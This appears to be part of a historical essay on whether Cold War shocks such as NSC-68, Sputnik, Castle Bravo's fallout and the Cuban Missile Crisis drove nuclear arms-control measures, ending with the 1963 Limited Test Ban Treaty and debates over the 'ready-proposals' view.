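On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb, Truman ordered a review of American military and foreign policy. Lilienthal had wanted a review because he hoped it would delay the weapon, and Acheson included it in the recommendation as a concession to him. The review produced NSC-68, a paper of about seventy pages that became the best-known argument for a worldwide military build-up against the Soviet Union.

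Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of planning at the State Department, supervised the drafting of NSC-68. Truman received the paper on 7 April 1950 but did not adopt it. It would have meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, he asked for an estimate of the cost instead. By early summer the paper's prospects were uncertain.

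North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. Truman accepted NSC-68's conclusions in September, and in December he approved a version with a detailed programme and declared a national emergency. Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* puts the military request at less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 and the figure for 1951 at more than $60 billion. Time's *Background For War* reported that Congress added $11.7 billion to a budget of about $14 billion in the first months of the war.

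NSC-68 is good evidence for the ready-proposals hypothesis. The paper was complete eleven weeks before the Korean War, and its author was still in office to press for it. A war would have raised military spending in any case, but fighting in Korea did not by itself require a larger atomic programme or more weapons for Europe. Time's *The Presidency* described a two-year, $140 billion plan that covered both, along with civil defence. NSC-68 had already explained why the country should pay for all three.

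Burr cites research suggesting that the Soviet bomb also made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean invasion that began the Korean War. If so, the 1949 test helped to produce both the plan and the war that led to its funding.

### What Sputnik changed

Sputnik, which weighed 84 kilograms, reached orbit on 4 October 1957, and radio amateurs could hear its signal. A half-tonne satellite carrying a dog followed on 3 November. The rocket was a version of the R-7, which in August had become the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. The launches therefore suggested that the Soviet Union could soon hit American cities with hydrogen bombs. Teller called Sputnik a worse defeat than Pearl Harbor, and Arneson recalled that it "terrified the whole country".

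President Eisenhower was much calmer. He told reporters that the satellite had not raised his apprehensions "one iota". In private, a senior defence official pointed out to him that the Soviets had done the United States a favour, because sending a satellite over other countries had made it harder to object to American satellites photographing Soviet territory.

Much of what followed Sputnik had begun before it. Eisenhower had given the Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, top priority in 1955, and work on the Titan, Thor, Jupiter and Polaris missiles was also under way. An Army team under the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had been asking for years to launch a satellite. It got permission in November 1957 and succeeded on 31 January 1958, after the Navy's official entry exploded on the launch pad.

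| Measure | Date | Money | What existed before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for military research outside the rival armed services | February 1958 | About $520 million at the start | No equivalent agency |
| Extra defence money, largely for missiles and bombers | Early 1958 | About $1.3 billion | The main missile programmes |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), for civilian space work | Act signed 29 July 1958, opened 1 October | Inherited a budget of about $100 million a year | An aeronautics agency with 8,000 staff, founded in 1915 |
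| National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | About $1 billion over four years | Plans for student aid in Congress and the administration |

ARPA was the most novel of these responses to Sputnik. NASA was also a new agency, with a much wider task, but it took over the staff and laboratories of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. The education law came closest to the textbook use of a policy window. Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both of Alabama, had wanted federal aid for students well before Sputnik, and Elliott's subcommittee was holding hearings in the summer of 1957. That July the House narrowly rejected a bill to help build schools, and many members distrusted any federal role in education. After Sputnik, Hill and Elliott presented their plan as a matter of defence. The final act offered student loans, graduate fellowships, and money for teaching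 science, mathematics and foreign languages, but Congress dropped the general scholarships that they and the administration had proposed.

The Gaither Committee had less success, although its timing was very good. Eisenhower had set up the panel in spring 1957 to assess a plan for fallout shelters, and it had widened its study to cover nuclear strategy as a whole. Nitze helped write the report, which the members presented to Eisenhower on 7 November, four days after the second Sputnik. They wanted to raise the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and to spend about $44 billion over five years, roughly half of it on shelters. Newspapers obtained the main findings in December. Eisenhower refused to publish the report and rejected the shelter programme and most of the other spending.

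The federal government's own budget tables show how differently the two presidents responded. American fiscal years then ended on 30 June.

| Fiscal year | National defence spending |
|---|---|
| 1950 | $13.7 billion |
| 1951 | $23.6 billion |
| 1952 | $46.1 billion |
| 1953 | $52.8 billion |
| 1957 | $45.4 billion |
| 1958 | $46.8 billion |
| 1959 | $49.0 billion |
| 1960 | $48.1 billion |

American military spending nearly quadrupled between 1950 and 1953 but rose by only about 8 per cent in the two years after Sputnik. The Korean War probably explains most of the difference, since the United States was not fighting a war in 1957. Eisenhower's beliefs mattered too. He had long thought that excessive military spending would damage the economy, and as a former general he could say so without looking weak.

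### The missile gap

Eisenhower's restraint left him open to the charge that the Soviet Union was getting ahead. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The columnist Joseph Alsop and Democratic senators, including Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, warned of a coming "missile gap", and Kennedy used the claim in his 1960 presidential campaign.

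At the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles ready to fire. The United States had about a dozen, as well as 32 shorter-range Polaris missiles on two submarines and a much larger force of long-range bombers. The Soviets had built very few launch sites for their R-7 missile because it was so large and slow to fuel. Meanwhile Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

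Secrecy, which usually helps the defenders of existing policy, hurt them here. Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 spy flights that gave him good reason to doubt the alarm, but he would not publish them, and they did not cover enough Soviet territory to settle the question. Satellite pictures mostly settled it in 1961. That September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. By then President Kennedy had expanded the American missile programmes, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

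### Falling behind, or facing a common danger

Fermi and Rabi had described the hydrogen bomb as a danger to all humanity. Some of their opponents partly agreed, including McMahon, who wrote that arms races lead to war. So Truman's advisers knew about the idea of a shared danger, but it had little effect on what they did.

The Soviet test and Sputnik sped up the arms race partly because both were successes for a rival government. Americans feared what that government might do with its new abilities, so matching those abilities was the obvious remedy. An accident with an American weapon would have raised different questions.

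One reason both events sped up the arms race is that the United States could match Soviet advances on its own. Congress could fund a missile or a scholarship within months, while any agreement on restraint needed Soviet consent, which the talks of 1946 had failed to get. Presidents also had more to fear from wrongly holding back, which could get them blamed for a catastrophe, than from racing unnecessarily, which risked wasting money. In 1949, secrecy added to the pressure to race by excluding people who might have argued for restraint. But secrecy cannot be the main explanation, because everybody knew about Sputnik and the public debate was still mostly about catching up.

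### Scientists in the White House

Sputnik also gave scientists a place in the White House, which they had lacked in 1949. Truman had set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951, but it sat inside the Office of Defense Mobilization and had little contact with the president. Eisenhower met its members on 15 October 1957, eleven days after the launch. Its chairman, Rabi, urged him to appoint a full-time science adviser. Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and by December he had moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

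Killian and the committee helped design NASA and argued for putting it under civilian control. They could also tell Eisenhower directly when they thought the armed services were exaggerating a danger or asking for a weapon that would not work, whereas Oppenheimer and Conant had reached only Acheson in the winter of 1949. Bethe, who in 1950 had led twelve physicists in a public appeal against the first use of hydrogen bombs, was now among the president's advisers. In 1958 he and his colleagues helped prepare for talks with the Soviet Union on ending nuclear tests.

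## What did the fallout from Castle Bravo change, and why was there no treaty by 1961?

The test-ban talks that Bethe and his colleagues were preparing for in 1958 concerned the danger of radioactive fallout, which most people had first heard about four years earlier. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. Radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. A month later the prime minister of India proposed that the nuclear powers stop testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped in November 1958, but they had not agreed on a treaty to make the halt permanent when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

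### The test and the people downwind

The planners expected an explosion of about 6 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT) and got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the mistake to the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The usual explanation is that they treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert, but that it also produced a lot of tritium. The exact details were still secret sixty years later, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

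The extra power probably did not cause the disaster. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the Defense Department, that the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, because a 7-megaton bomb tested later that spring made a cloud almost as large. The designers had also told the test's commanders in February that 15 megatons was possible. Exploding the bomb on a coral reef was a worse problem, because the fireball sucked up some ten million tons of pulverised coral, which fell back as radioactive dust. A hydrogen explosion in 1952 had produced little local fallout, and the planners wrongly concluded from this that they did not need to move anyone beforehand.

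Two days after the explosion, the Navy evacuated 64 people from Rongelap Atoll and 18 who were fishing at a neighbouring atoll. By then the Rongelap islanders had received about 130 roentgens of radiation, when the limit for the Americans running the test was 3.9. Many developed skin burns, lost hair and had low blood counts. The Navy also evacuated 154 people from Utirik, farther east, but left about 400 on Ailuk, where the expected dose was several times the American limit. Kunkle and Ristvet point out that ships were available to move them.

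The tuna boat *Lucky Dragon* was about 85 miles east of the explosion, outside the danger area marked on charts. That area was meant to keep foreign observers from measuring the bombs and had little to do with fallout. White ash fell on the 23 crewmen, who were ill by the time they got home.

### How the secret got out

The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department tried to control what the public learned about Bravo, but they lost control when the *Lucky Dragon* reached the port of Yaizu on 14 March. Newspapers had the story two days later. Japan had no atomic secrecy law, so Japanese scientists analysed the ash and published its contents. American specialists refused, for security reasons, to give the crew's doctors the same information. Inspectors found radioactive tuna in the markets, which made the accident a food safety issue.

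Lewis Strauss, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and now chaired the Commission, told reporters on 31 March that an unexpected wind had carried the fallout south. The task force's weather officers protested that their forecast had been accurate. Strauss also caused alarm by saying that a hydrogen bomb could "take out a city". He privately told Eisenhower's press secretary that the fishing boat was probably a "Red spy ship".

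The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The Japanese public blamed the bomb. Some American doctors blamed his treatment, which had included more than seventy transfusions of blood and plasma and had probably given him hepatitis. He would not have needed treatment without the fallout. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from the tests.

The islanders had much less influence than the fishermen. In April 1954 the islanders' representatives petitioned the UN to end the tests or, failing that, to take every precaution. American officials called these suggestions "eminently reasonable" but continued the tests. The fishermen had a national press and a government that Washington needed as an ally, so their exposure to the fallout turned Bravo into a focusing event.

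### Nehru's standstill

On 2 April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru told the Indian parliament that nuclear tests should stop at once. He asked for "some sort of" standstill agreement covering at least the explosions, even if an end to making and storing the weapons had to wait (House of the People, *Parliamentary Debates*, 1954). He also wanted the nuclear powers to publish what they knew about the bombs' effects, and countries without the bomb to speak out.

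The American plan of 1946 had required international ownership of mines and reactors, while Nehru's required governments only to stop nuclear tests, which other countries could often detect from far away. He could propose it a month after Bravo because it needed almost no drafting, which suggests that Kingdon's warning about starting from scratch applies mainly to complicated measures.

The idea was not entirely new. Fermi and Rabi had secretly suggested something close to it in 1949, and Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a moratorium on large tests to Eisenhower on 5 February 1954, more than three weeks before Bravo. The secret American *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) records Murray's proposal. In 1953, Indian diplomats had also persuaded the UN General Assembly to provide for private disarmament talks among the main powers, and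 Nehru now wanted those talks to take up the standstill.

The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb* describes Nehru's proposal as largely ignored, and in public it was. But in early April John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, suggested to Eisenhower that they explore a halt to hydrogen bomb tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected on 30 April, in *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954), that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking the agreement. By late May, according to a memorandum by his assistant Merchant (1954), Dulles himself feared that a moratorium would hold back missile work and discourage American scientists. In June he advised against it, and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence policy, agreed.

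The administration also discouraged its allies from raising the subject. That November Dulles talked the French premier, Pierre Mendès France, out of proposing a moratorium at the UN. In May 1955 he approved the conclusion that the United States should accept a moratorium only as part of a complete disarmament agreement with safeguards, which was a remote prospect. Bravo had put a test ban on the government's agenda within five weeks, but fourteen months after the explosion official policy was still to refuse one.

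### The movement that came afterwards

Most of the organisations that campaigned for a test ban did not exist in March 1954. In Japan, a petition that began among housewives in Tokyo's Suginami district spread across the country and had more than 30 million signatures by August 1955, from a population of about 90 million. Its organisers used existing women's groups, unions and local councils, but there had been no national campaign against the bomb before the accident.

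In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Russell, Einstein and nine other signatories, nearly all of them scientists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and called for scientists from both sides to meet. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and later conferences kept the name. There, Soviet and Western scientists could discuss arms control in private, including how to detect tests.

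Adlai Stevenson brought the issue into American electoral politics in 1956 when, as the Democratic candidate for president, he proposed that the United States take the lead in ending hydrogen bomb tests. Eisenhower dismissed the idea as dangerous, and in October the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, embarrassed Stevenson by praising the proposal. Stevenson lost heavily, though for many reasons besides this one.

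The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957 and grew to about 25,000 members, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *Nuclear Protest Movements*. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling released a petition in which 11,000 scientists from 49 countries, including 2,875 Americans, called for a test-ban treaty.

American poll results changed a good deal, partly because the questions changed. In autumn 1956, Gallup found that only about a quarter of Americans favoured stopping hydrogen bomb tests. In April 1957, 63 per cent said the United States should stop if every other country did, including the Soviet Union. A year later, after the Soviet Union had announced a halt, about 60 per cent opposed following it. In late 1959, when both sides were observing a moratorium, 77 per cent wanted to extend it. Most Americans seem to have wanted a mutual halt and distrusted a one-sided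 one.

### Strontium in milk and teeth

Public attention to a disaster usually fades within months, but concern about fallout grew for years after Bravo, partly because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept testing, and partly because exposure could be measured in ordinary households.

Large explosions threw strontium-90 into the stratosphere, and it fell over the whole world for years. It has a half-life of about 29 years. Because it resembles calcium chemically, it passes from rain to grass, from grass to cows, and from milk into the bones and teeth of growing children. Laboratories could measure it at each stage. By the late 1950s American health officials and consumer groups were publishing figures for milk in different cities, so newspapers could report on fallout even in months without a bomb test. The figures rose in early 1959, after testing had stopped, as older debris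 continued to fall.

In December 1958 a committee of scientists and residents in St. Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The strontium in a tooth roughly reflects how much was in the child's diet while the tooth was forming. The survey collected around 300,000 teeth over the next decade. Its first results, published in November 1961, showed more strontium in the teeth of children born later in the 1950s. The results came too late to affect the moratorium, but the collection had already involved thousands of families.

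Even with measurements of strontium, scientists disagreed about how much damage it did. Pauling multiplied a very small risk by the world's population and predicted many thousands of deaths and birth defects. Government scientists such as Willard Libby replied that the dose was small compared with natural radiation. Both could be right, because the disagreement was partly about whether a tiny risk to each person is acceptable when billions of people bear it without their consent.

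Officials made things worse for themselves by reassuring the public selectively. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), when the Atomic Energy Commission prepared its first full statement on fallout in February 1955, Strauss removed the passage on genetic effects because the underlying report indicated that little was known about them. Three years later, an American diplomat expected a UN scientific report to be "overwhelmingly reassuring" except for a sentence or two on genetics, and predicted those would get all the headlines.

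### Why Eisenhower changed his mind

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a large series of tests and announced that it would stop testing if others did. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called the timing "peculiar", since the Americans were about to begin their own series. In private, his advisers were close to accepting a halt to testing.

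The best evidence of their reasons is a record of a meeting on 26 April, which Dulles sent to the president (Dulles 1958, *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*). Dulles said that unless the United States soon showed an interest in reducing arms, it might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years. He asked whether better warheads were worth the country's "moral isolation". He thought only an initiative on nuclear testing offered a real chance of action, because the other possible initiatives, on missiles, outer space and bomb materials, all had serious drawbacks.

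James Killian, the president's new science adviser, answered the military objection. His committee had concluded that the United States would be ahead in warheads after its summer tests, and that inspectors could monitor a halt to testing. Strauss and Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, disagreed. Strauss predicted that the Soviets would bargain the number of monitoring stations down from 70 to ten or fewer. John McCloy, one of four outside advisers at the meeting, thought even ten would be worth having.

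The technical case for stopping was less settled than Killian made it sound. Bethe had led the study behind it, whose members came from the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. They said they could not agree on whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily, according to conclusions the State Department later printed. Killian's committee had gone beyond the study's conclusions and made a political judgment as well as a scientific one.

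Wittner says public clamour "contributed substantially" to the moratorium. Knopf, who studied the test-ban protests in detail, makes a narrower claim in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018). He argues that Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, and that protest at home and abroad made him give priority to the issue of testing. Once negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the content of the talks.

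The April record fits Knopf's version better. Dulles talked constantly about opinion in allied countries and how it might affect their governments. He did not mention SANE or American voters, most of whom opposed matching the Soviet halt in testing. Diplomacy also mattered. Some outside advisers liked an early announcement mainly because it might reduce pressure for a summit meeting, and Britain would not stop testing until Congress amended the 1946 law against sharing atomic information, which it did that summer.

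Dulles advised against a moratorium in June 1954, while the *Lucky Dragon* crew were in hospital. Four years later he recommended one, in a State Department letter that described further testing as bringing a slight military gain and great political damage. By then, prolonged protest had made it politically damaging to refuse a halt, and the Soviet announcement had made it more so. Killian could also give Eisenhower scientific advice without going through the Pentagon or Strauss's Commission. Strauss's objections would probably have prevailed again without the scientists, and it is hard to see why Dulles would have wanted a halt at all if there had been no protests.

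### From the Conference of Experts to the moratorium

Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out whether a test ban could be policed, and Khrushchev agreed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with delegations from four Western and four Communist countries. The scientists agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land, plus ten ships. They thought it would have a good chance of detecting explosions down to about 5 kilotons, roughly a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the site when instrument readings could not distinguish an underground test from an earthquake.

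The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same and treaty talks began. All three nuclear powers hurried to finish their tests that autumn, and testing stopped after the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Each government had made its own promise to stop testing, but there were no inspectors, and any of the three could end the moratorium by announcement.

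### The argument over underground tests

Open-air tests are easy to detect because their debris drifts across borders and aircraft can collect it. Debris from an underground explosion stays buried, and the explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. The experts had relied largely on one American underground test, from 1957. More tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than the experts had expected, so many more earthquakes each year would look like possible bombs.

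American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959, and the Soviet side saw it as an attempt to go back on an agreement. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large cavern could muffle the signal by a factor of as much as 300. By the spring Killian had a report on concealing underground explosions, which the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists among his papers. Digging such a cavern in secret would have been extremely difficult, but opponents of a treaty could now point to a method of cheating.

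In February 1960 the United States tried to avoid the problem by proposing to ban all tests in the air and under water, but only those underground tests strong enough to register at least 4.75 on the scale used for earthquakes. The Soviet Union accepted in March, on the condition that the governments also promised not to carry out smaller tests while they studied detection further. Eisenhower agreed to that in principle. The main questions left were how long the promise would last, who would staff the posts, and how many inspections each side could demand in a year. The Americans wanted about 20, and in July the Soviet Union offered three.

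Neither figure had a firm scientific basis. Three random visits might deter some cheating, and 20 could still miss a well-hidden test. American officials wanted a number large enough to convince the Senate, which had to approve any treaty by a two-thirds vote. Soviet officials saw each visit as a chance to spy, and they had shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960. A summit in Paris, where a test ban was to be a main subject, collapsed two weeks later.

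President Kennedy reopened the talks in March 1961 and soon offered to accept as few as 12 inspections. The Soviet Union still offered only three and also demanded that a three-member board run the control system, with a Soviet member who could veto its decisions. By then Khrushchev seems to have been losing interest. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled that Khrushchev told him in July that tests would resume in the autumn. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States resumed underground tests on 15 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever.

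Better-prepared negotiators might have agreed on a number between three inspections and 12. But both sides had influential people who wanted to go on testing, and Soviet leaders objected to foreign inspectors in 1961 for much the same reason as in 1946. Public pressure could make a government stop testing for a while, but it could not settle how many earthquakes inspectors should investigate.

A simpler agreement, banning only tests in the atmosphere, would have dealt with the strontium. Those tests produced almost all the fallout and could be detected without inspectors. In November 1958, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee suggested concentrating on them, and in April 1959 Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union an atmospheric ban. Khrushchev refused because it would have let the Americans continue testing underground, although he accepted much the same agreement in 1963.

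## Did the Cuban Missile Crisis teach leaders restraint?

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He ordered a naval blockade and demanded their removal. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them, in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to take American missiles out of Turkey. During the crisis Kennedy told his brother that the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and even, according to Allison's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2022). The danger was greater than Kennedy knew, because more than a hundred short-range nuclear weapons had already reached Cuba without American intelligence noticing, according to Buchleiter's *Crises as Catalysts*. Both leaders also had trouble controlling their forces after deploying them, a problem that Glaeser (2025) puts at the centre of the crisis.

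Histories usually trace three agreements to those thirteen days. All three had earlier versions.

| Measure | Date | What existed before October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link between Washington and Moscow (the "hotline") | Signed 20 June 1963, working from 30 August | Faster contact between leaders was an item in the broad disarmament plans that both governments put forward in 1962 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Signed 5 August 1963 | An American and British draft, tabled in Geneva on 27 August 1962 |
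| Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America | Opened for signature 14 February 1967 | Brazil had suggested such a zone at the UN in September 1962 |

By 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, among others, had promoted a direct link between Washington and Moscow. Allison writes that messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took 11 hours to get through during the crisis. The United States proposed the link again in December 1962, and in April 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to set it up without waiting for a general disarmament treaty. The link was a pair of teleprinters, though Allison describes it as a telephone line. Officials chose teleprinters because they thought written messages were harder to misunderstand. The hotline is the best evidence that Kennedy and Khrushchev learned something from the crisis, because it addressed a specific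 problem both had just experienced. It was also cheap, and neither side had to give up a weapon for it.

The Latin American nuclear-free zone took much longer. Costa Rica had made a similar proposal to the Organization of American States in 1958. During the crisis, Brazil and several neighbours put a draft resolution before the UN, and American officials briefly hoped it might give Khrushchev a dignified way to remove the missiles. Cuba wanted the zone to include Puerto Rico and the Panama Canal, and wanted the United States to give up its base at Guantánamo. The sponsors did not press for a vote. In April 1963 the presidents of five countries, including Brazil and Mexico, called for a treaty, and Mexico led the negotiations after Brazil's 1964 military coup. None of these governments had nuclear weapons to give up, but the crisis had shown them that other countries' weapons could endanger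 the region. Mexican diplomats kept working on the treaty long after the alarm had passed.

### Two drafts and a quarrel over numbers

By early 1962 James Goodby, an American official who worked on the Geneva talks, had concluded that a ban on all nuclear tests was probably out of reach. He decided to prepare two treaties. One would ban every test and rely on automatic seismographs and some on-site inspections. The other would ban only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and need no inspectors.

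Goodby and a junior colleague, Thomas Pickering, wrote most of the partial treaty that summer. They took it through five drafts with the British before the Pentagon saw it. ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, later published interviews in which both men described the work. Goodby recalled that hardly anyone else in the State Department wanted to work on the subject. When he had an idea for the president, he gave it to the British Embassy, which sent it to Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, who raised it with Kennedy. Goodby says this "worked like a charm" for about three years.

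The United States and Britain tabled both drafts on 27 August 1962 and invited the Soviet Union to choose. It refused both.

The Soviet position began to move after the crisis, although at first on the full test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the Soviet government had rejected all on-site inspections from late 1961. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three a year, which he thought met an American offer. At the end of October the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed inspections with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, and the Soviet side understood Dean to say that two to four would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and Kennedy told Khrushchev so.

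The American figure had already fallen far below 20. That number was meant to cover a fifth of the unexplained tremors in Soviet territory each year, but Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Burr and Montford report that the analysts' work was so highly classified that nobody found the mistake for several years. Soviet scientists were right to challenge the estimates in 1959.

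By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. In secret talks Goodby took a National Geographic map to the Soviet mission and marked where the Americans wanted their seismographs, and the Soviet diplomats marked where they wanted theirs in the United States. But they would not discuss inspection procedures until the Americans accepted three inspections. Goodby and his colleagues hoped that generous procedures would help persuade the Senate to accept a low number, but most of them doubted that it would ever approve three.

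Khrushchev felt cheated, and in April 1963, at his house on the Black Sea, he explained why to Norman Cousins. Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and a founder of SANE, had been carrying messages between Khrushchev, Kennedy and the Pope. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections on the understanding that this would bring a treaty, and the Americans had then asked for more. He said he could not go back to his colleagues a second time. Cousins had brought Kennedy's assurance that the misunderstanding was honest. On his return, he told Kennedy about the conversation and urged him to make a dramatic offer of peace.

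An agreement on five inspections might still have failed. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

### The speech and the Moscow talks

Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, asking Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and that senior envoys would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a comprehensive test ban. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

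The speech seems to have improved the mood more than it changed the diplomacy. Kennedy and Macmillan had been writing to Khrushchev about a high-level meeting since April, and he had agreed two days before the speech. Kennedy also gave up fairly little with the pledge on testing, because both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests at the end of 1962. But Goodby thought a public promise from the president mattered to Khrushchev, who believed that American negotiators had misled him about numbers.

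Opinion in Washington was moving towards a partial test ban. In May 1963, 34 senators sponsored a resolution in favour of banning tests in the atmosphere and under water. One of them, Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, had been a critic of the full ban. On 2 July Khrushchev said in East Berlin that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests, and he suggested a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact alongside it.

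Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, had instructions to seek a comprehensive ban and fall back on the partial one. The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The negotiators discussed the comprehensive ban but made no progress on it, and Harriman and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, politely put off the non-aggression pact. The text that the three governments initialled on 25 July was Goodby and Pickering's draft "with very minor changes", in Goodby's words. The Americans dropped an exception for peaceful explosions, which Soviet negotiators disliked, and kept a clause allowing countries to withdraw.

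Ten days was enough because the hard drafting had been done a year earlier. This strongly supports the ready-proposals hypothesis, and Buchleiter gives much of the credit to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy's administration had set up in September 1961 and which worked on a limited ban while the Geneva talks were stuck. But a ready proposal was clearly not sufficient, since the same text had been on the table in Geneva throughout the crisis.

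### Eighty votes to nineteen

The Joint Chiefs of Staff could have stopped the treaty in the Senate by testifying against it. In April they had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. On 9 July, just before Harriman left, Kennedy met privately with Vice President Johnson, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, to discuss the Chiefs' opposition. The Acronym Institute (2007) described the recording of this meeting when the Kennedy Library released it. McNamara himself thought that letting every country test freely would be riskier for the United States than a treaty.

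The administration won the Chiefs over by accepting their conditions. The United States would continue a vigorous programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing, and improve its ability to detect other countries' tests. The Office of the Historian's *August 1963* lists a statement of 12 August in which the Chiefs noted their concerns and supported ratification.

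Kennedy also asked for help from outside the government. Cousins and James Wadsworth, who had negotiated on the test ban for Eisenhower, organised a citizens' committee that bought advertisements and recruited business, labour and church leaders. Letters to Congress had run heavily against the treaty at first, but by September about 80 per cent of Americans supported it in polls. Edward Teller and other scientists who wanted to continue testing spoke against it, while Kennedy courted doubtful Republicans. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two-thirds, and it took effect in October.

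The campaign drew on people the fallout movement had organised years before the missile crisis. They influenced the Senate vote more than the treaty's terms, which matches Knopf's finding about the 1958 protests.

### Did Kennedy need the lesson?

Many accounts say that leaders learned from the crisis. Allison argues that it convinced Kennedy that nuclear powers had to restrain themselves if they wanted their enemies to do the same, and that the halt to atmospheric tests applied that lesson. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), the crisis began "the most successful effort in human history to turn back nuclear dangers". Buchleiter uses the case to argue that the war in Ukraine could eventually revive arms control in the same way.

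The nuclear historian Sarah Bidgood disagrees. In her *Foreign Policy* article *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility* (2022), she argues that the crisis left the two governments deeply suspicious of each other and that they made almost no progress for eight months. She also points out that the ideas they eventually agreed on predated the crisis. Kennedy had spoken of ending the "deadly arms race" when he took office, and in the autumn of 1961 his administration produced a disarmament plan with the seeds of many later agreements. Bidgood doubts that the crisis would have had the same influence on diplomacy without those existing options.

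Her later work extends the argument to other crises. For a Stanford talk, *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control*, Bidgood (2024) used psychological research on "wake-up calls" to test the belief that close calls drive leaders to negotiate, and concluded that the evidence does not support it. In an interview, *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, Bidgood (2025) says that arms control followed only some nuclear crises, and that in those cases the leaders had already believed in it. She compares what presidents thought before their election with what they did in office, and finds that their beliefs changed little. For Kennedy, she says, the missile crisis "helped to create a window of opportunity".

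Bidgood does not claim that the crisis was irrelevant. She quotes George Bunn, the disarmament agency's lawyer, who thought it had awakened both governments' interest in an accommodation and given Kennedy more authority to get a treaty through the Senate. In another talk, *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, she sets out to explain how crises and existing beliefs work together.

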